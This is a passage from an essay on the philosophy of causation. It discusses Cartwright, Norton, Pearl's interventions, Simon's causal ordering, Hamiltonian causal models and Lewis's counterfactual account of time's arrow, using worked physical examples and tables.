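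Cartwright concludes that two worlds could share all their laws of association but differ in their causal laws. Some patterns of probability fit only one set of causal laws, but in general they fit several. The same is true of Pearl's graphs, since the same probabilities can fit both fire → smoke and smoke → fire.

Her condition doesn't refer to time. Statistical dependence is symmetric, but her condition can still distinguish a cause from its effect because different factors are held fixed in each direction. To test whether smoking causes heart disease, we hold fixed the other causes of heart disease, and to test the reverse, we hold fixed the other causes of smoking. She doubted that anyone would find a convincing case of backward causation, but she was prepared to call a later event a cause if it raised the probability of an earlier one in every test situation. Like Pearl's account, hers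 distinguishes causes from effects but doesn't explain why causes come first.

### Field's problem

Hartry Field opens *Causation in a physical world* (2003) with the conflict between Russell, who thought the concept of cause useless, and Cartwright, who thought science would be crippled without it. Both agree that the fundamental theories of physics contain nothing about causes, and Cartwright infers that these theories are incomplete. Corry (2006), in *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature*, credits Field with suggesting that reconciling the two views is now the central problem in the metaphysics of causation.

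The laws of physics aren't much help in choosing strategies, which makes the conflict sharper. Hanging a mosquito net over a child's bed is a good way to prevent malaria, but as with Russell's slot machine, something from outside might interfere. Eagle (2007) points out in *Pragmatic Causation* that to derive the child's safety from the laws, we would need to specify the state of an enormous region, and that the derivation would treat everything in the region alike. The result depends on the net, but also on the absence of a meteorite. Nobody can control the whole region, and the derivation gives no reason to concentrate on the net.

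Eagle sees three ways to respond. We could eliminate causes, as Russell wanted, but then we would lose the reason for buying nets. We could try to reduce causal laws to physical ones, but he thinks this fails because we have to set aside the unlikely accidents, and the laws of physics don't contain the probabilities that would make them unlikely. That leaves supplementing physics with something else. Yet he also thinks that two possible worlds with exactly the same fundamental physical facts can't differ in what causes what. Whether this is compatible with saying that physics needs a supplement depends on what "more than the laws" means.

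### Three senses of "more than the laws"

A causal claim could go beyond the laws of physics in at least three ways:

1. It uses a vocabulary that physics lacks. "Robbery" is a word of this kind. Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, notes that we can describe a bank robbery in minute detail, down to the picking of the lock, without ever using it.
2. It depends on how things are arranged as well as on the laws. The laws of motion don't settle when high tide is in Dover, but they do so together with the positions of the sun and moon and the shape of the coast. In general, the arrangement includes a system's initial conditions (its state at the start) and its boundary conditions (what happens at its edges).
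3. It states a fact that no physical description settles, however complete. Two worlds could then match in their laws and in every physical detail of their histories and still have different causes in them.

Only claims of the last kind conflict with the idea that physics is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, separating views on which physical facts make causal claims true, directly or indirectly, from views on which something else does.

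Cartwright's argument establishes that causal claims and physical laws use different vocabulary. It also makes a good case that causes depend on how things are arranged. Two towns could both have the rates of smoking, exercise and heart disease in the table. In one town, exercise protects the heart. In the other, it does nothing, but a gene that protects the heart also makes people enjoy exercise. Urging people to exercise would reduce heart disease in the first town but not in the second, although the statistics are the same. But the towns differ physically, because the people in them have different cells, and a biologist could find the difference. The example shows that the laws of physics and a list of correlations don't determine which strategy works, but it doesn't rule out that the laws and the cells together do.

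Her two worlds with the same laws of association don't strengthen the argument, because they show that probabilities can fail to determine the causes, not that a complete physical history would. Her starting point also counts against causes that no physical description determines. If two worlds have identical physical histories, everyone who tries a strategy gets the same result in both, so a hidden difference in causes could never help anyone choose a better strategy.

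Pearl's examples show that a causal model contains information that its solutions and probabilities don't, but not that this information is about anything non-physical. He is right that equations don't express what his do-operator expresses, and that two models can match on every observed probability but give different predictions about interventions. However, his two circuits behave identically until someone holds Y at 0 because the difference between them is in the wiring, which anyone can see by taking off the cover. Likewise, a sufficiently detailed physics of lawns, hoses and clouds would predict whether it rains after someone hoses the lawn.

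Eagle argues that even if we add the entire initial state of the world to the laws, and can therefore derive everything that happens, nothing in the derivation distinguishes causes from background conditions. A complete history includes the net and the healthy child, but not what would have happened without the net.

To work out what would have happened without the net, we could take the state of the world at dusk, remove the net, leave everything else as it was, and use the laws to calculate what follows. Besides the laws, this calculation relies on an instruction to change one thing at dusk and keep the rest of that moment the same. If the laws also determine earlier states from later ones, we could instead remove the net from the state of the world at dawn and calculate backwards. The result would be a different evening, and we would have to say that taking down a net in the morning changes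 what happened the night before. The laws permit this calculation as much as the first, although nobody reasons this way.

So the laws, even together with a complete description of one moment, give us no reason to prefer one instruction to the other. That reason might lie in a general feature of how processes start, which would be a fact about how the world is arranged, or in the situation of the people who have to decide what to do. We can't tell which from Cartwright's argument or Pearl's formalism, and neither gives us grounds to add a third possibility outside physics altogether.

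### Norton's dilemma

John Norton doubts that there is any general fact about causes for philosophers to discover. He argues against "causal fundamentalism", the view that cause and effect govern nature and that each science has to find the particular form they take in its own field. He poses a dilemma about whether requiring a science to conform to cause and effect restricts what it may claim about the world. If it does, we should be able to state a restriction that holds for all sciences, and nobody has managed to. If it doesn't, the word "cause" is an "empty honorific", because calling a science causal adds nothing.

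Norton's case against a universal restriction is mostly historical. Aristotle explained motion partly by the goals that things move towards, and seventeenth-century physicists dropped such causes from mechanics. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but in 1901 a standard reference work still reported that all attempts to find a medium for gravity, or a finite speed for it, had failed. In the nineteenth century, philosophers and scientists reduced causation to determinism. Quantum theory, on the usual view, gives only a probability that a given radium atom will decay in the next thirty seconds, so philosophers responded that causes merely raise the probabilities of their effects. Norton thinks his dome defeats this idea too, because Newton's laws assign no probabilities to the times at which the mass might start to slide. Nor can we make all times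 equally likely. There are infinitely many one-second intervals, so each would have to get a probability of zero, and the mass would have no chance of ever moving.

He contrasts causes with energy, which physicists, chemists and biologists all measure in joules and can follow as it changes from one form to another. Causes have no such scale. He compares them to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists thought heat was made of. Caloric doesn't exist, but heat spreading along a metal bar behaves as if it were a conserved fluid, because no heat is turned into work. In suitable circumstances, the world likewise behaves as if it contained causes.

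The Stanford Encyclopedia gives James Woodward's reply that a notion can be useful without being universal. Norton assumes that a restriction that doesn't hold for every science is no restriction at all. Woodward (2014), in *A Functional Account of Causation*, argues that we should judge causal thinking by the goals it serves, not by whether it fits a metaphysical theory or our intuitions. Causal thinking that helps doctors and engineers is worth having even if it fails for entangled particles or a mass on top of a dome.

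This is a good reply for Cartwright and Pearl, since neither needs a law of causality that holds everywhere. Particular causal claims also have content. In the example above, the claim that smoking causes heart disease implies that the rate would fall from 0.205 to 0.175 if everyone stopped, and that could turn out to be false. Norton's dilemma is about a general principle, so it doesn't apply to claims like this. It is still a problem for anyone who thinks philosophers can know in advance that all of nature must be causal.

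Norton has since moved some way towards Woodward. Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, admits that his original dilemma oversimplified, because labelling things as causes can be useful even if it adds no facts. The division between flowers and weeds, for example, has no basis in botany but is useful to florists. He now thinks the interventionist use of the label is especially valuable because it marks processes that people can manipulate. For the same reason, he wouldn't apply the label where nobody can intervene, such as to the currents of molten metal that produce the earth's magnetic field. On his version, some interventions are just things that people do, like throwing a switch, and he takes them for granted without analysing them as causes. This avoids the charge of circularity, but it makes causation depend on human abilities, as he readily accepts.

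Norton and Cartwright still disagree about whether causal claims add facts to those the sciences have already found. If "the sciences" include medicine, they have little left to disagree about, because doctors learned that smoking is harmful by asking what causes disease. If the term covers only the laws of physics, Norton is wrong, because those laws alone don't determine which strategies work.

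### Physics and causal talk as two languages

In *Causal Stance*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) treat physics and causal talk as languages with different purposes. We write f = ma in what they call the Physical Stance and a := f/m in the Causal Stance. The second uses Pearl's assignment sign because people can generally change a body's acceleration by changing the force on it but can't easily do the reverse. A thermometer is a clearer case, since the temperature of a room changes the reading but nobody can warm the room by moving the mercury. The causal version distinguishes situations that the equation alone does not, without adding any new force or energy to the physical one.

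This is the same difference in vocabulary, and so far the two researchers' argument is well supported. They then apply the distinction to mental causation, the question of whether thoughts and wishes make anything happen. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that thoughts and wishes seem to have nothing left to cause. Suppose Ann wants coffee and reaches for a cup. Her wish depends on the state of her brain, and that state is already enough to move her arm. Kim relied on the principle that physical causation is closed, meaning roughly that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

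Ohmura and Kuniyoshi reply that Kim confused this principle with determinism. Physics may show that physical states fix other physical states, but without a notion of cause it can't show that all the causes of physical events are physical. They are right that the two claims differ. Tomorrow's state of the world may fix today's, but hardly anyone would infer that tomorrow's state causes today's. So someone who rejects mental causes needs a premise about causes in addition to the laws of physics.

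They also offer a two-level model to show that a causal language could consistently allow mental causes. The lower level consists of physical states. The upper level selects an equation for those states to satisfy, and a feedback mechanism measures how far the states are from satisfying it and corrects them. A mental cause is a change in which equation is selected. If we replace every := in the model with =, we get an ordinary physical system in which physical states determine everything.

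A heating system with a programmable thermostat works similarly. At eleven at night the controller lowers the target from 20 to 16 degrees, and the room cools. Opening a window also cools the room but doesn't change the target. So the target influences the temperature and not the reverse, which is a real causal asymmetry. But the controller is a physical device, and nobody would say that the heating system has causes that aren't physical. The researchers acknowledge that the upper level of their model also includes additional physical parts that do the selecting. Physical causation fails to be closed in their model only because they classify those parts as mental. Showing that one part of Ann's brain can control another doesn't answer Kim's question, which was whether her wish does anything beyond what her brain does.

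They limit their dualism to description and leave open what the mind ultimately is. With that restriction, the model shows that talk of mental causes needn't contradict deterministic physics. But it gives no evidence that mental causes exist. To have such evidence, we would need to know what happens when someone's wishes change and the rest of their circumstances don't.

Norton would go further and say that the whole dispute is about definitions. His example is a dish of water: warming it makes more molecules escape from its surface. If causes are whatever we can use to change something else, the temperature of the water causes the molecules to escape, even though temperature is a higher-level description than molecules. If causes have to transfer energy to their effects, it probably doesn't. The water evaporates at the same rate whichever definition we choose. Norton's view seems right about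 water, where we know all the relevant facts. It is less convincing about minds, because even after we choose a definition, it is still a factual question whether changing a wish changes what a person does.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi point out that turning a causal model into a physical one is much easier than the reverse, because we only have to replace each := with an equals sign. Going from the physical model to the causal one requires finding out which quantities respond to which, and they know of no established method for doing that.

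## Pearl's division of the world into a system and its outside

Turning a symmetric equation into a causal one requires finding out which quantity responds to the other. The obvious way is to change one and see what happens to the other. Whoever makes the change has to act from outside the system, and Pearl bases his answer to Russell on this fact.

### Pearl's reply to Russell

Let a be the air pressure around a barometer and b the barometer's reading, both in kilopascals (kPa). On an ordinary day the weather makes a = 100 and the barometer makes b = a. These equations have the same solution as b = 100 and a = b, so Russell would say they give us no reason to call either quantity the cause. Pearl agrees that the equations are symmetrical, but he thinks that when we compare "a causes b" with "b causes a", we are talking about more than one set of equations.

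To test whether a causes b, we remove the equation for a by putting the barometer in a chamber and pumping out air until a = 90. We leave the equation b = a in place, and the reading falls to 90. To test whether b causes a, we instead remove the equation for b by pushing the needle to 90 with a finger. The weather still makes a = 100, so the pressure doesn't change. The two claims are about different models, each missing a different equation.

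Pearl imagines Russell interrupting here to ask how there can be two models when there is only one world, which all the equations of physics describe together. Pearl concedes that in a model of the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear." The pump and the finger would be part of the model, and their movements would follow from the same equations as everything else. But scientists rarely study the entire universe. They carve out a piece and call it "in", then call the rest "out" and summarise it by boundary conditions. Pearl thinks this choice creates the asymmetry that lets us talk about causes.

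On his account, a causal model uses the same symmetric equations as physics to describe normal conditions, and adds three things:

1. a distinction between what is in the system and what is outside it
2. the assumption that each equation stands for an independent mechanism, so that we have to keep it as a separate equation
3. interventions, which we interpret as surgery on those mechanisms

Pearl attributes the direction of causation mainly to the distinction between what is inside the system and what is outside it, but the independence of the mechanisms seems at least as important. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the air pressure because the barometer and the weather work independently, and drawing a boundary around the barometer wouldn't make them independent.

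Pearl's example of tax policy shows what happens when we move the boundary between a system and its outside. Governments usually change taxes in response to economic conditions or political pressure, so in a model built from past data, the tax rate is endogenous. An economist who evaluates a new tax should treat the rate as exogenous, because she wants to compare policies under the same economic conditions. Pearl complains that economists treat it as exogenous throughout, even when fitting the model to past data. Moving the tax rate outside the system removes the arrow from the economy to taxes but keeps the arrow from taxes to the economy, so no arrow is reversed in this example.

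### The hand and the eye

Pearl argues that the way we carve up the universe determines the direction of cause and effect. His example is a drawing by Descartes in which a person's hand, eye and brain form one connected system. As a whole, he says, the system is just a mess of particles and photons that obey Schrödinger's equation. If we carve out the part around the object, the motion of the hand causes a light ray to change its angle. If we carve out the brain instead, the light ray causes the hand to move, which he calls "precisely the opposite direction".

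However, the same hand changes the light and responds to it, at different times. Suppose someone is moving her hand towards a target. Let h be the hand's distance from the target in centimetres, and let l be the distance she sees. At each moment l = h, and by the next moment she has moved her hand closer by half of l. If she starts 8 cm away, the first three distances are 8, 4 and 2 cm.

Now disturb this at the second moment, either with a prism that makes the hand look 2 cm further away than it is, or by pushing the hand 2 cm further away:

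| | First moment | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | hand 8, seen 8 | hand 4, seen 4 | hand 2, seen 2 |
| Prism at the second moment | hand 8, seen 8 | hand 4, seen 6 | hand 1, seen 1 |
| Push at the second moment | hand 8, seen 8 | hand 6, seen 6 | hand 3, seen 3 |

Pushing her hand changes what she sees. The prism changes where her hand goes next, but not where it was when the light left it. The causal arrows therefore run from the hand to the light, and from the light to the hand's later position. Pearl's two ways of dividing the world into a system and its outside pick out different links in this chain, and both point forward in time. They seem to point in opposite directions only if we leave out the times and write "hand" for both positions.

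To reverse an arrow, we would have to put a later state outside the system. Without disturbances, the hand's distance halves at each step, so it doubles at each step counting backwards. On paper, we can treat the third position as exogenous and calculate the earlier ones from it. If we set it to 1, the second position becomes 2 and the first becomes 4. But nobody can change where her hand was by pushing it afterwards. Drawing a line between hand and brain doesn't explain why outside influence reaches only the future.

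In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael discusses the same passage from Pearl and agrees with him that the direction of causation is an artifact of which variables we choose as exogenous. She adds that once we have chosen, there are still objective facts about what varies with what, and that models with different boundaries are complementary. This describes the two halves of the hand–eye system well. It is harder to accept that the direction between a particular position of the hand and the light that leaves it depends on our choice, because the prism and the push give the same results whatever we choose.

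Pearl also told Carroll about a possible physical clue to the direction of causation. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had conjectured that we judge the direction by energy. The sun involves enormously more energy than the rooster, so we take the sun to influence the rooster and not the reverse. This can't be a general rule, since the light that enters an eye carries far less energy than the arm movement it triggers.

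### Heating a gas

Simon also published a more exact method in 1953, which he called causal ordering. We start with as many equations as unknowns, find the smallest groups of equations that we can solve on their own, and solve them. Then we put the results into the remaining equations and repeat. Variables we solve for later depend on the earlier ones that appear in their equations.

The method works well on a gas in a cylinder with a piston. For an ideal gas,

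PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. One mole of gas at 300 K (27 °C) and 100 kPa, which is about atmospheric pressure, takes up 24.9 litres. Suppose we heat it to 360 K. If the piston is clamped, the volume can't change and the pressure rises to 120 kPa. If the piston is free to move and carries a fixed weight, the gas expands until its pressure is back at 100 kPa, and the volume is then 29.9 litres.

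Each arrangement gives three equations:

| | Clamped piston | Free, weighted piston |
|---|---|---|
| Piston | V = 24.9 litres | P = 100 kPa |
| Heater | T = 360 K | T = 360 K |
| Gas | PV = nRT | PV = nRT |

With the clamp, we can solve for V and T first and then get P from the gas law, so volume and temperature determine pressure. With the free piston, we start with P and T and get V from the gas law, so pressure and temperature determine volume. Experiments confirm both orderings. If we move the clamp to halve the volume at 360 K, the pressure doubles to 240 kPa. If we load the free piston until the pressure on the gas doubles, the volume halves to 15.0 litres.

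The arrow between pressure and volume has switched direction because the apparatus is different. The boundary runs around the gas in both cases, and the way we write the gas law doesn't matter, since Simon's method gives the same result for P = nRT/V as for V = nRT/P.

Simon's method can still give the wrong causal direction if the equations describe the system badly. Suppose someone describes the clamped gas by writing P = 120 kPa in place of V = 24.9 litres. At 360 K the solution is the same, but Simon's method now makes pressure determine volume. Heating the gas to 390 K exposes the mistake. Under the new equations, the pressure should stay at 120 kPa and the volume should grow to 27.0 litres, but in fact the volume stays at 24.9 litres and the pressure rises to 130 kPa. Simon's method therefore relies on Pearl's assumption that each equation stands for a separate mechanism, and we can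 test whether an equation does.

The gas also shows how hard it can be to meet that assumption. In the model of the free piston, the equation for volume is V = nRT/P. To predict what would happen if someone held the volume at 24.9 litres at 360 K, we would use Pearl's surgery, crossing out this equation and keeping P = 100 kPa. But a real clamp would give a pressure of 120 kPa, because the gas law still holds and the weight no longer sets the pressure once the clamp fixes the volume.

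We can fix this with a finer model that includes the motion of the piston. Heating raises the pressure, the extra pressure pushes the piston outwards, and the expansion lowers the pressure again until the forces balance. In this model the clamp replaces the equation for the piston's motion, and the gas law gives the right pressure. With either apparatus, volume and temperature determine the pressure at each moment. Pressure affects volume only a little later, by moving the piston, and the clamp blocks that influence. So the switch in direction was another loop through time, which the equations for the final, balanced state had represented as a single arrow. The level of detail in our model affects which arrows we draw, but at each level the apparatus determines whether those arrows give the right predictions.

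### A universe with no outside

Pearl's claim that causality disappears from a model of the universe goes further than his mathematics requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he first introduces interventions in the do-calculus as changes to a model, without any variable to represent an outside agent. We can cross out an equation in a model of the universe just as we can in any other model. Elsewhere in the lecture, Pearl says that the theory of gravitation lets us predict what would happen to the tides if the gravitational constant suddenly halved, though nobody outside the universe could make that change. A model of the universe lacks only a physical process that would correspond to crossing out the equation. How much this matters depends on whether interventions have to be physically possible.

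Even if interventions require something outside the system, most causal claims are unaffected, because they concern systems smaller than the universe. A finger that pushes a barometer's needle, for example, is outside the barometer but still part of the universe. Pearl's concession threatens only the claim that the state of the whole universe at one time causes its state at another, since nothing outside the universe could intervene on it.

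Another objection is that some influences, such as gravity, can't be removed even from a small system. Soft interventions, which the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines studied in 2007, avoid this problem because they leave the existing causal arrows in place. For example, a rocket engine can push an asteroid while the sun keeps pulling it.

Adding weight to the free piston is a soft intervention. Suppose the piston has an area of 100 square centimetres and the gas is at 360 K and 100 kPa. Adding about 20 kg raises the pressure by about 20 kPa, which compresses the gas from 29.9 litres back to 24.9. The atmosphere and the original weight press down as before, so soft interventions answer the objection about gravity. They don't help with the universe as a whole, however, because the extra weight has to come from outside the system.

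Woodward and several other philosophers have turned Pearl's remark into an argument for neo-Russellianism. Biologists and economists study open systems, which their surroundings can affect, so interventions are possible and there are causes to find. Fundamental physics describes the entire universe, which is a closed system. Nothing can intervene on it, so causal claims about it are neither true nor false. If this argument worked, interventionists could use it to explain both why there are causes in economics and why there are none in fundamental physics.

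Reutlinger, in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, argues against the claim that causal talk makes no sense for closed systems. One of his objections is that Woodward requires interventions only to be logically possible, and it is logically possible to intervene on a closed system. For example, an extra particle could have entered a universe of Newtonian particles and changed the velocity of one of them. Newton's laws tell us what would have happened next. Someone might reply that a universe with an extra particle would be a different universe. Reutlinger answers that a very similar universe is good enough for working out a counterfactual. This seems right, and it undermines the claim. But the extra particle comes from outside the original system, so his example shows that we can imagine an outside, not that we can do without one.

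He also argues that the appeal to open systems is circular. A system is open if outside causes can affect it, so the argument uses causes to explain why there are causes. It also assumes that interventions affect only what comes later, which is part of what neo-Russellians want to explain. If we drop that assumption, we can use the time-symmetric laws to calculate an altered earlier state from an altered later one, and the possibility of intervening gives no direction in time. This is a serious problem for using the boundary to explain why causes come first. The hand–eye example also required the assumption that the prism did not affect the past.

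Reutlinger's last objection is that Pearl's remark is about method. An experimenter has to stand outside the system she is investigating, but it doesn't follow that causal claims have no meaning without an outside. Pearl's lecture alone would make me give this objection less weight, because there he defines causes by the results of surgery, and a definition is more than advice about experiments. But he also told Carroll that he wants to capture how people think, "and not the way nature is constructed". On that reading, his division into in and out explains how people use symmetric equations to reason about causes, but leaves open what makes their conclusions true.

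### Laws for the parts and laws for the whole

Another response to Pearl's concession is to question why we should start with the whole universe. In *Causal Content and Global Laws*, Ismael uses "globalism" to mean the assumption that the most basic laws relate the state of the universe at one time to its state at another. She thinks Russell took this for granted and should have started with the laws for nature's simplest components.

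She argues that a law for a whole system can leave out information about its parts. Suppose that in some machine A is always twice B, and that a third quantity C is 6 when A is 4 and B is 2. Either A or B might cause C, with C = 1.5A in the first case and C = 3B in the second. Both rules fit everything the machine ever does, but if we held B at 2 and raised A to 6, C would be 9 under the first rule and 6 under the second. The law for the whole machine doesn't cover this case, because A would no longer be twice B. To find out which rule is right, we have to take the machine apart and vary A separately.

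Ismael compares this to repairing a washing machine. Like the engineer with Pearl's circuit, a mechanic needs to know how each part works, which she can't learn from a formula for the whole wash.

She considers the obvious reply that if physics allows every possible arrangement of the parts, then there is a possible universe for each intervention, and we can recover the information from global laws after all. She answers that we believe in those possible universes only because we already know how the parts behave and combine. This is convincing as an account of how physicists learn about the world, since they test components in laboratories and have never compared two universes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the view that laws for subsystems fit most day-to-day physics better than global ones.

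But laws for components can be as symmetric in time as laws for the universe. Even for two colliding balls, Newton's laws determine the earlier velocities from the later ones. Ismael says she is concerned with where the content of causal claims comes from, not with their direction in time. Her view supports Pearl's assumption of separate mechanisms and explains why we lose causal information when we put everything into one model. It doesn't explain why pushing on a component affects what it does next and not what it did before.

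### Hamiltonian Causal Models

A recent proposal builds the division between a system and its controls into the mathematics of physics. Rancati, Welling and Locatello (2026), in *Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models*, start with the Hamiltonian, a function H that gives the energy of a system for each of its possible states. For a position q and the matching momentum p, Hamilton's equations are

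dq/dt = ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Once we know H, these equations give the motion. In a Hamiltonian Causal Model, every observed variable has its own "bath", an unobserved environment with which it exchanges heat. The baths supply the randomness, as the exogenous variables do in Pearl's models. The energy is the sum of terms for each variable alone, its coupling to the other variables, its coupling to its bath, and the baths themselves.

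An intervention changes one or more of the adjustable energy terms, for example by stiffening a spring. It never changes Hamilton's equations, so the modeller doesn't have to delete a law of nature. The modeller also specifies which interventions an operator is permitted to make. One variable has a causal effect on another if two permitted ways of controlling the first lead to different probabilities for the second's path over time. There is an arrow between them if an energy term also couples them directly.

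Two beads are joined by a spring, and each is attached by another spring to its own anchor. The beads pull on each other equally. If an operator can move only the first bead's anchor, there is an arrow from the first bead to the second and none back. If she can move both anchors, there are arrows in both directions. If she can't move either, there are no arrows, although the beads still pull on each other. This last case is a small version of Pearl's closed universe, because there are no interventions to compare. Rancati and colleagues give another example, a system coupled to a device that responds to it, with every control fixed.

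The definition suits engineers, who want to know what their controls can do, but it is less satisfactory as an account of which things are causes. The second bead pulls on the first whether or not anyone can reach its anchor, and on Woodward's view, an imaginary intervention would be enough to reveal that influence. Defining arrows by an operator's options also brings the theory close to perspectivalism, although those options are physical facts about the equipment.

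Rancati and colleagues link causes to entropy production, which measures how irreversible a process is. For a single variable, they take the ratio of the probability of a recorded path to the probability of the same path played backwards, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The average is zero if every path is as likely backwards as forwards. If changing one variable's controls changes this average for another variable, the first must have a causal effect on the second, because the average depends only on the probabilities of the second variable's paths.

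They tested the measure in computer simulations. In one, they drove the first of ten coupled oscillators by either raising its control setting steadily from 0 to 1, or raising it to 4 and then lowering it to 1. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the driven oscillator's average final positions differed by 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But entropy production was 0.366 lower for the steady rise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across repeated estimates. In another simulation, they gave a three-variable system the same two pulses in opposite orders. The total effect on the sum of the variables differed by 0.002, again indistinguishable from zero, while entropy production differed by 0.417.

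These results show that comparing endpoints or totals can miss a real effect. The researchers acknowledge that comparisons of whole paths other than entropy production could also find it. The oscillator test measured the same oscillator that the controls drove, so it didn't test whether one oscillator affected another.

A third set of simulations comes closer to the question of which variables are connected. The researchers generated ten random networks of 15 variables, most of them with loops, and gave each network three different kinds of coupling. They then slowly changed the control of one variable and looked for changes in the entropy production of the others:

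| Type of coupling | Share of true connections found | Share of reported connections that were true | Average number of errors per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 97% | 78% | 1.1 |
| Sigmoid | 96% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Cubic | 97% | 75% | 1.4 |

The method missed very few connections, but between a fifth and a quarter of those it reported were false. It also needed interventions, in addition to entropy production, to find the direction of causation. The forces between two variables in these systems are symmetric, meaning that the force on the first changes with the position of the second exactly as the force on the second changes with the position of the first. Rancati and colleagues point out that without interventions, one can therefore learn from the data only which variables are connected. The controls introduce the asymmetry, because each one changes only the energy terms assigned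 to its own variable.

The researchers describe cause and effect as arising from the irreversibility of thermodynamic processes, but they define an arrow without reference to entropy. Their network test needs a system that is out of equilibrium. At equilibrium, the response they measure is zero even for connected variables, although moving a control could still change another variable's path. Entropy production can therefore be used to detect some causal effects, but under their definition, causal effects can occur without it.

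The models also assume a direction in time. An operator may base her next move on what has already happened, but not on what happens later. Each run starts from the same distribution of initial states whatever she does later, and the baths are initially statistically independent. Hamilton's equations don't require any of these assumptions, and they would work equally well if we fixed the distribution of final states and let the initial one vary.

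## Why interventions change the future and not the past

A modeller who fixes the initial states and lets the final ones vary has already assumed that interventions affect only the future. Nobody doubts this assumption, but it is hard to find anything in the equations that justifies it.

Take the two balls of equal mass again. Ball A comes in at 3 m/s and ball B at −1 m/s, and they exchange velocities. Now suppose a hammer had hit B just after the exchange and added 2 m/s to its velocity. Newton's laws allow two answers to the question of what else would have been different:

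| | Incoming velocities (m/s) | Outgoing velocities (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No hammer | A 3, B −1 | A −1, B 3 |
| Hammer, same past | A 3, B −1 | A −1, B 5 |
| Hammer, same future | A 1, B −1 | A −1, B 3 |

If we keep the incoming velocities fixed, B leaves at 5 m/s instead of 3. If we keep the outgoing velocities fixed, B must have been moving at only 1 m/s before the blow, so A must have come in at 1 m/s instead of 3. Both histories obey Newton's laws, but only the first seems like something a hammer blow could cause.

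The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the hammer comes from, connects it with a remark about electric charges. Frisch had proposed that each charge contributes to the electromagnetic field a part that spreads outwards from it, and that this part would be missing if the charge were. Earman, in *Sharpening the Electromagnetic Arrow(s) of Time*, replied that judging such counterfactuals is "an invitation to a contest of conflicting intuitions". He points out that we can write the total field F in two ways:

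F = F_ret + F_in
F = F_adv + F_out

The field can be written as F_ret + F_in or as F_adv + F_out, and the two sums are equal at every place and time. F_ret spreads outwards from the charges, and F_in is the field that came in from elsewhere. F_adv converges on the charges, and F_out is the remaining field that goes out. Maxwell's equations allow us to remove the charges while keeping either F_in or F_out the same. If we keep F_in, the field differs only after the charges would have acted, but if we keep F_out, it differs before.

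The hammer came from outside the system of two balls, so neither answer broke a law. But the hammer and the person holding it are also part of the world. If she didn't swing it, a world in which she did would be in a different state at that moment. Under laws with two-way determination, a different state now requires a different state at every earlier time. So we can't suppose a different present with the same past without breaking a law somewhere.

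### Lewis's small miracle

The philosopher David Lewis accepted this consequence and tried to use it. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) analyses causes as links in chains of counterfactuals, and counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, which are complete histories that might have happened. On this definition, which doesn't mention time, "If A, then C" is true, roughly, when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but not C.

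His example is President Nixon and a button that launches a nuclear attack. Everything is in working order, and nobody could stop the missiles. Nixon doesn't press the button, but if he had, there would have been a nuclear war. Kit Fine objected that Lewis's analysis makes this false, because a world in which the signal somehow fizzles out is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

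| | What happens | Match with actual history | Violations of our laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses, war follows | Perfect until just before the press | One small |
| World 2 | Nixon presses, and every law holds | Never perfect | None |
| World 3 | As World 1, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Perfect until just before, approximate afterwards | Two small |
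| World 4 | As World 3, but every trace of the press vanishes too | Perfect except for a short interval | One small, one enormous |

Lewis calls the violations "miracles". The analysis gives the right result only if World 1 counts as the most similar to ours, so he ranks four considerations:

1. Most important is to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next is to make the region of perfect match as large as possible.
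3. Next is to avoid even small, local violations.
4. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

World 2 ranks lower because two histories that obey the same deterministic laws differ at all times if they differ at any time. World 3 requires a second miracle and still matches only approximately, since Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying an image of his finger is travelling into space. World 4 matches perfectly because all these traces are removed, but removing each kind requires its own miracle.

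The ranking treats past and future alike. Lewis thought the asymmetry comes from the world, because one small miracle is enough to make a world depart from actual history but not to make it rejoin that history. He attributed this to what he called overdetermination. A determinant of an event is a minimal set of conditions at some other time that, given the laws, guarantees the event. Events seldom have more than one determinant in their past, though there are exceptions, such as a death when two bullets hit the victim at once. Lewis thought that events have a great many determinants in their future, since countless combinations of traces would each guarantee that the event took place. He added that the asymmetry needn't exist in every universe, since one containing a single atom would have no traces.

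A small miracle does much the same job as Pearl's surgery. Pearl would replace the equation for Nixon's decision with "press", leave the equations for the wire and the missiles alone, and keep the exogenous variables at their actual values. Lewis is more careful about how the actual past leads into the altered present. If a match is lying a foot from the striking surface, then for someone to have struck it at noon, it would have had to start moving shortly before noon, so the past must differ slightly too. More importantly, Pearl lets the modeller decide what to hold fixed, while Lewis hoped to derive it. Had he succeeded, he would have explained why modellers are right to treat earlier states as exogenous.

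The past isn't always as fixed as Lewis's account requires. Maudlin points out that if John Kennedy had still been president in December 1963, he wouldn't have been assassinated that November. Lewis's ranking gives the same result, because bringing him back to life would take a far bigger miracle than deflecting a bullet. Lewis allowed for changes just before the event in question, but he hoped they would be too indefinite to look like backward causation. In this case, a difference in December implies a definite difference in November.

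### An egg that was never cracked

A more damaging problem is that traces don't determine the past in the way Lewis supposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his claim about overdetermination is false for the deterministic theories he had in mind. As Russell's slot machine example showed, the laws determine a later event only given the complete state of a large region, and the same is true for earlier events. A footprint, a photograph and a memory together are much less than a complete state, so they don't guarantee that anyone walked on the beach. Sand grains could fall into the shape of a foot without breaking any law of motion, although this is very unlikely.

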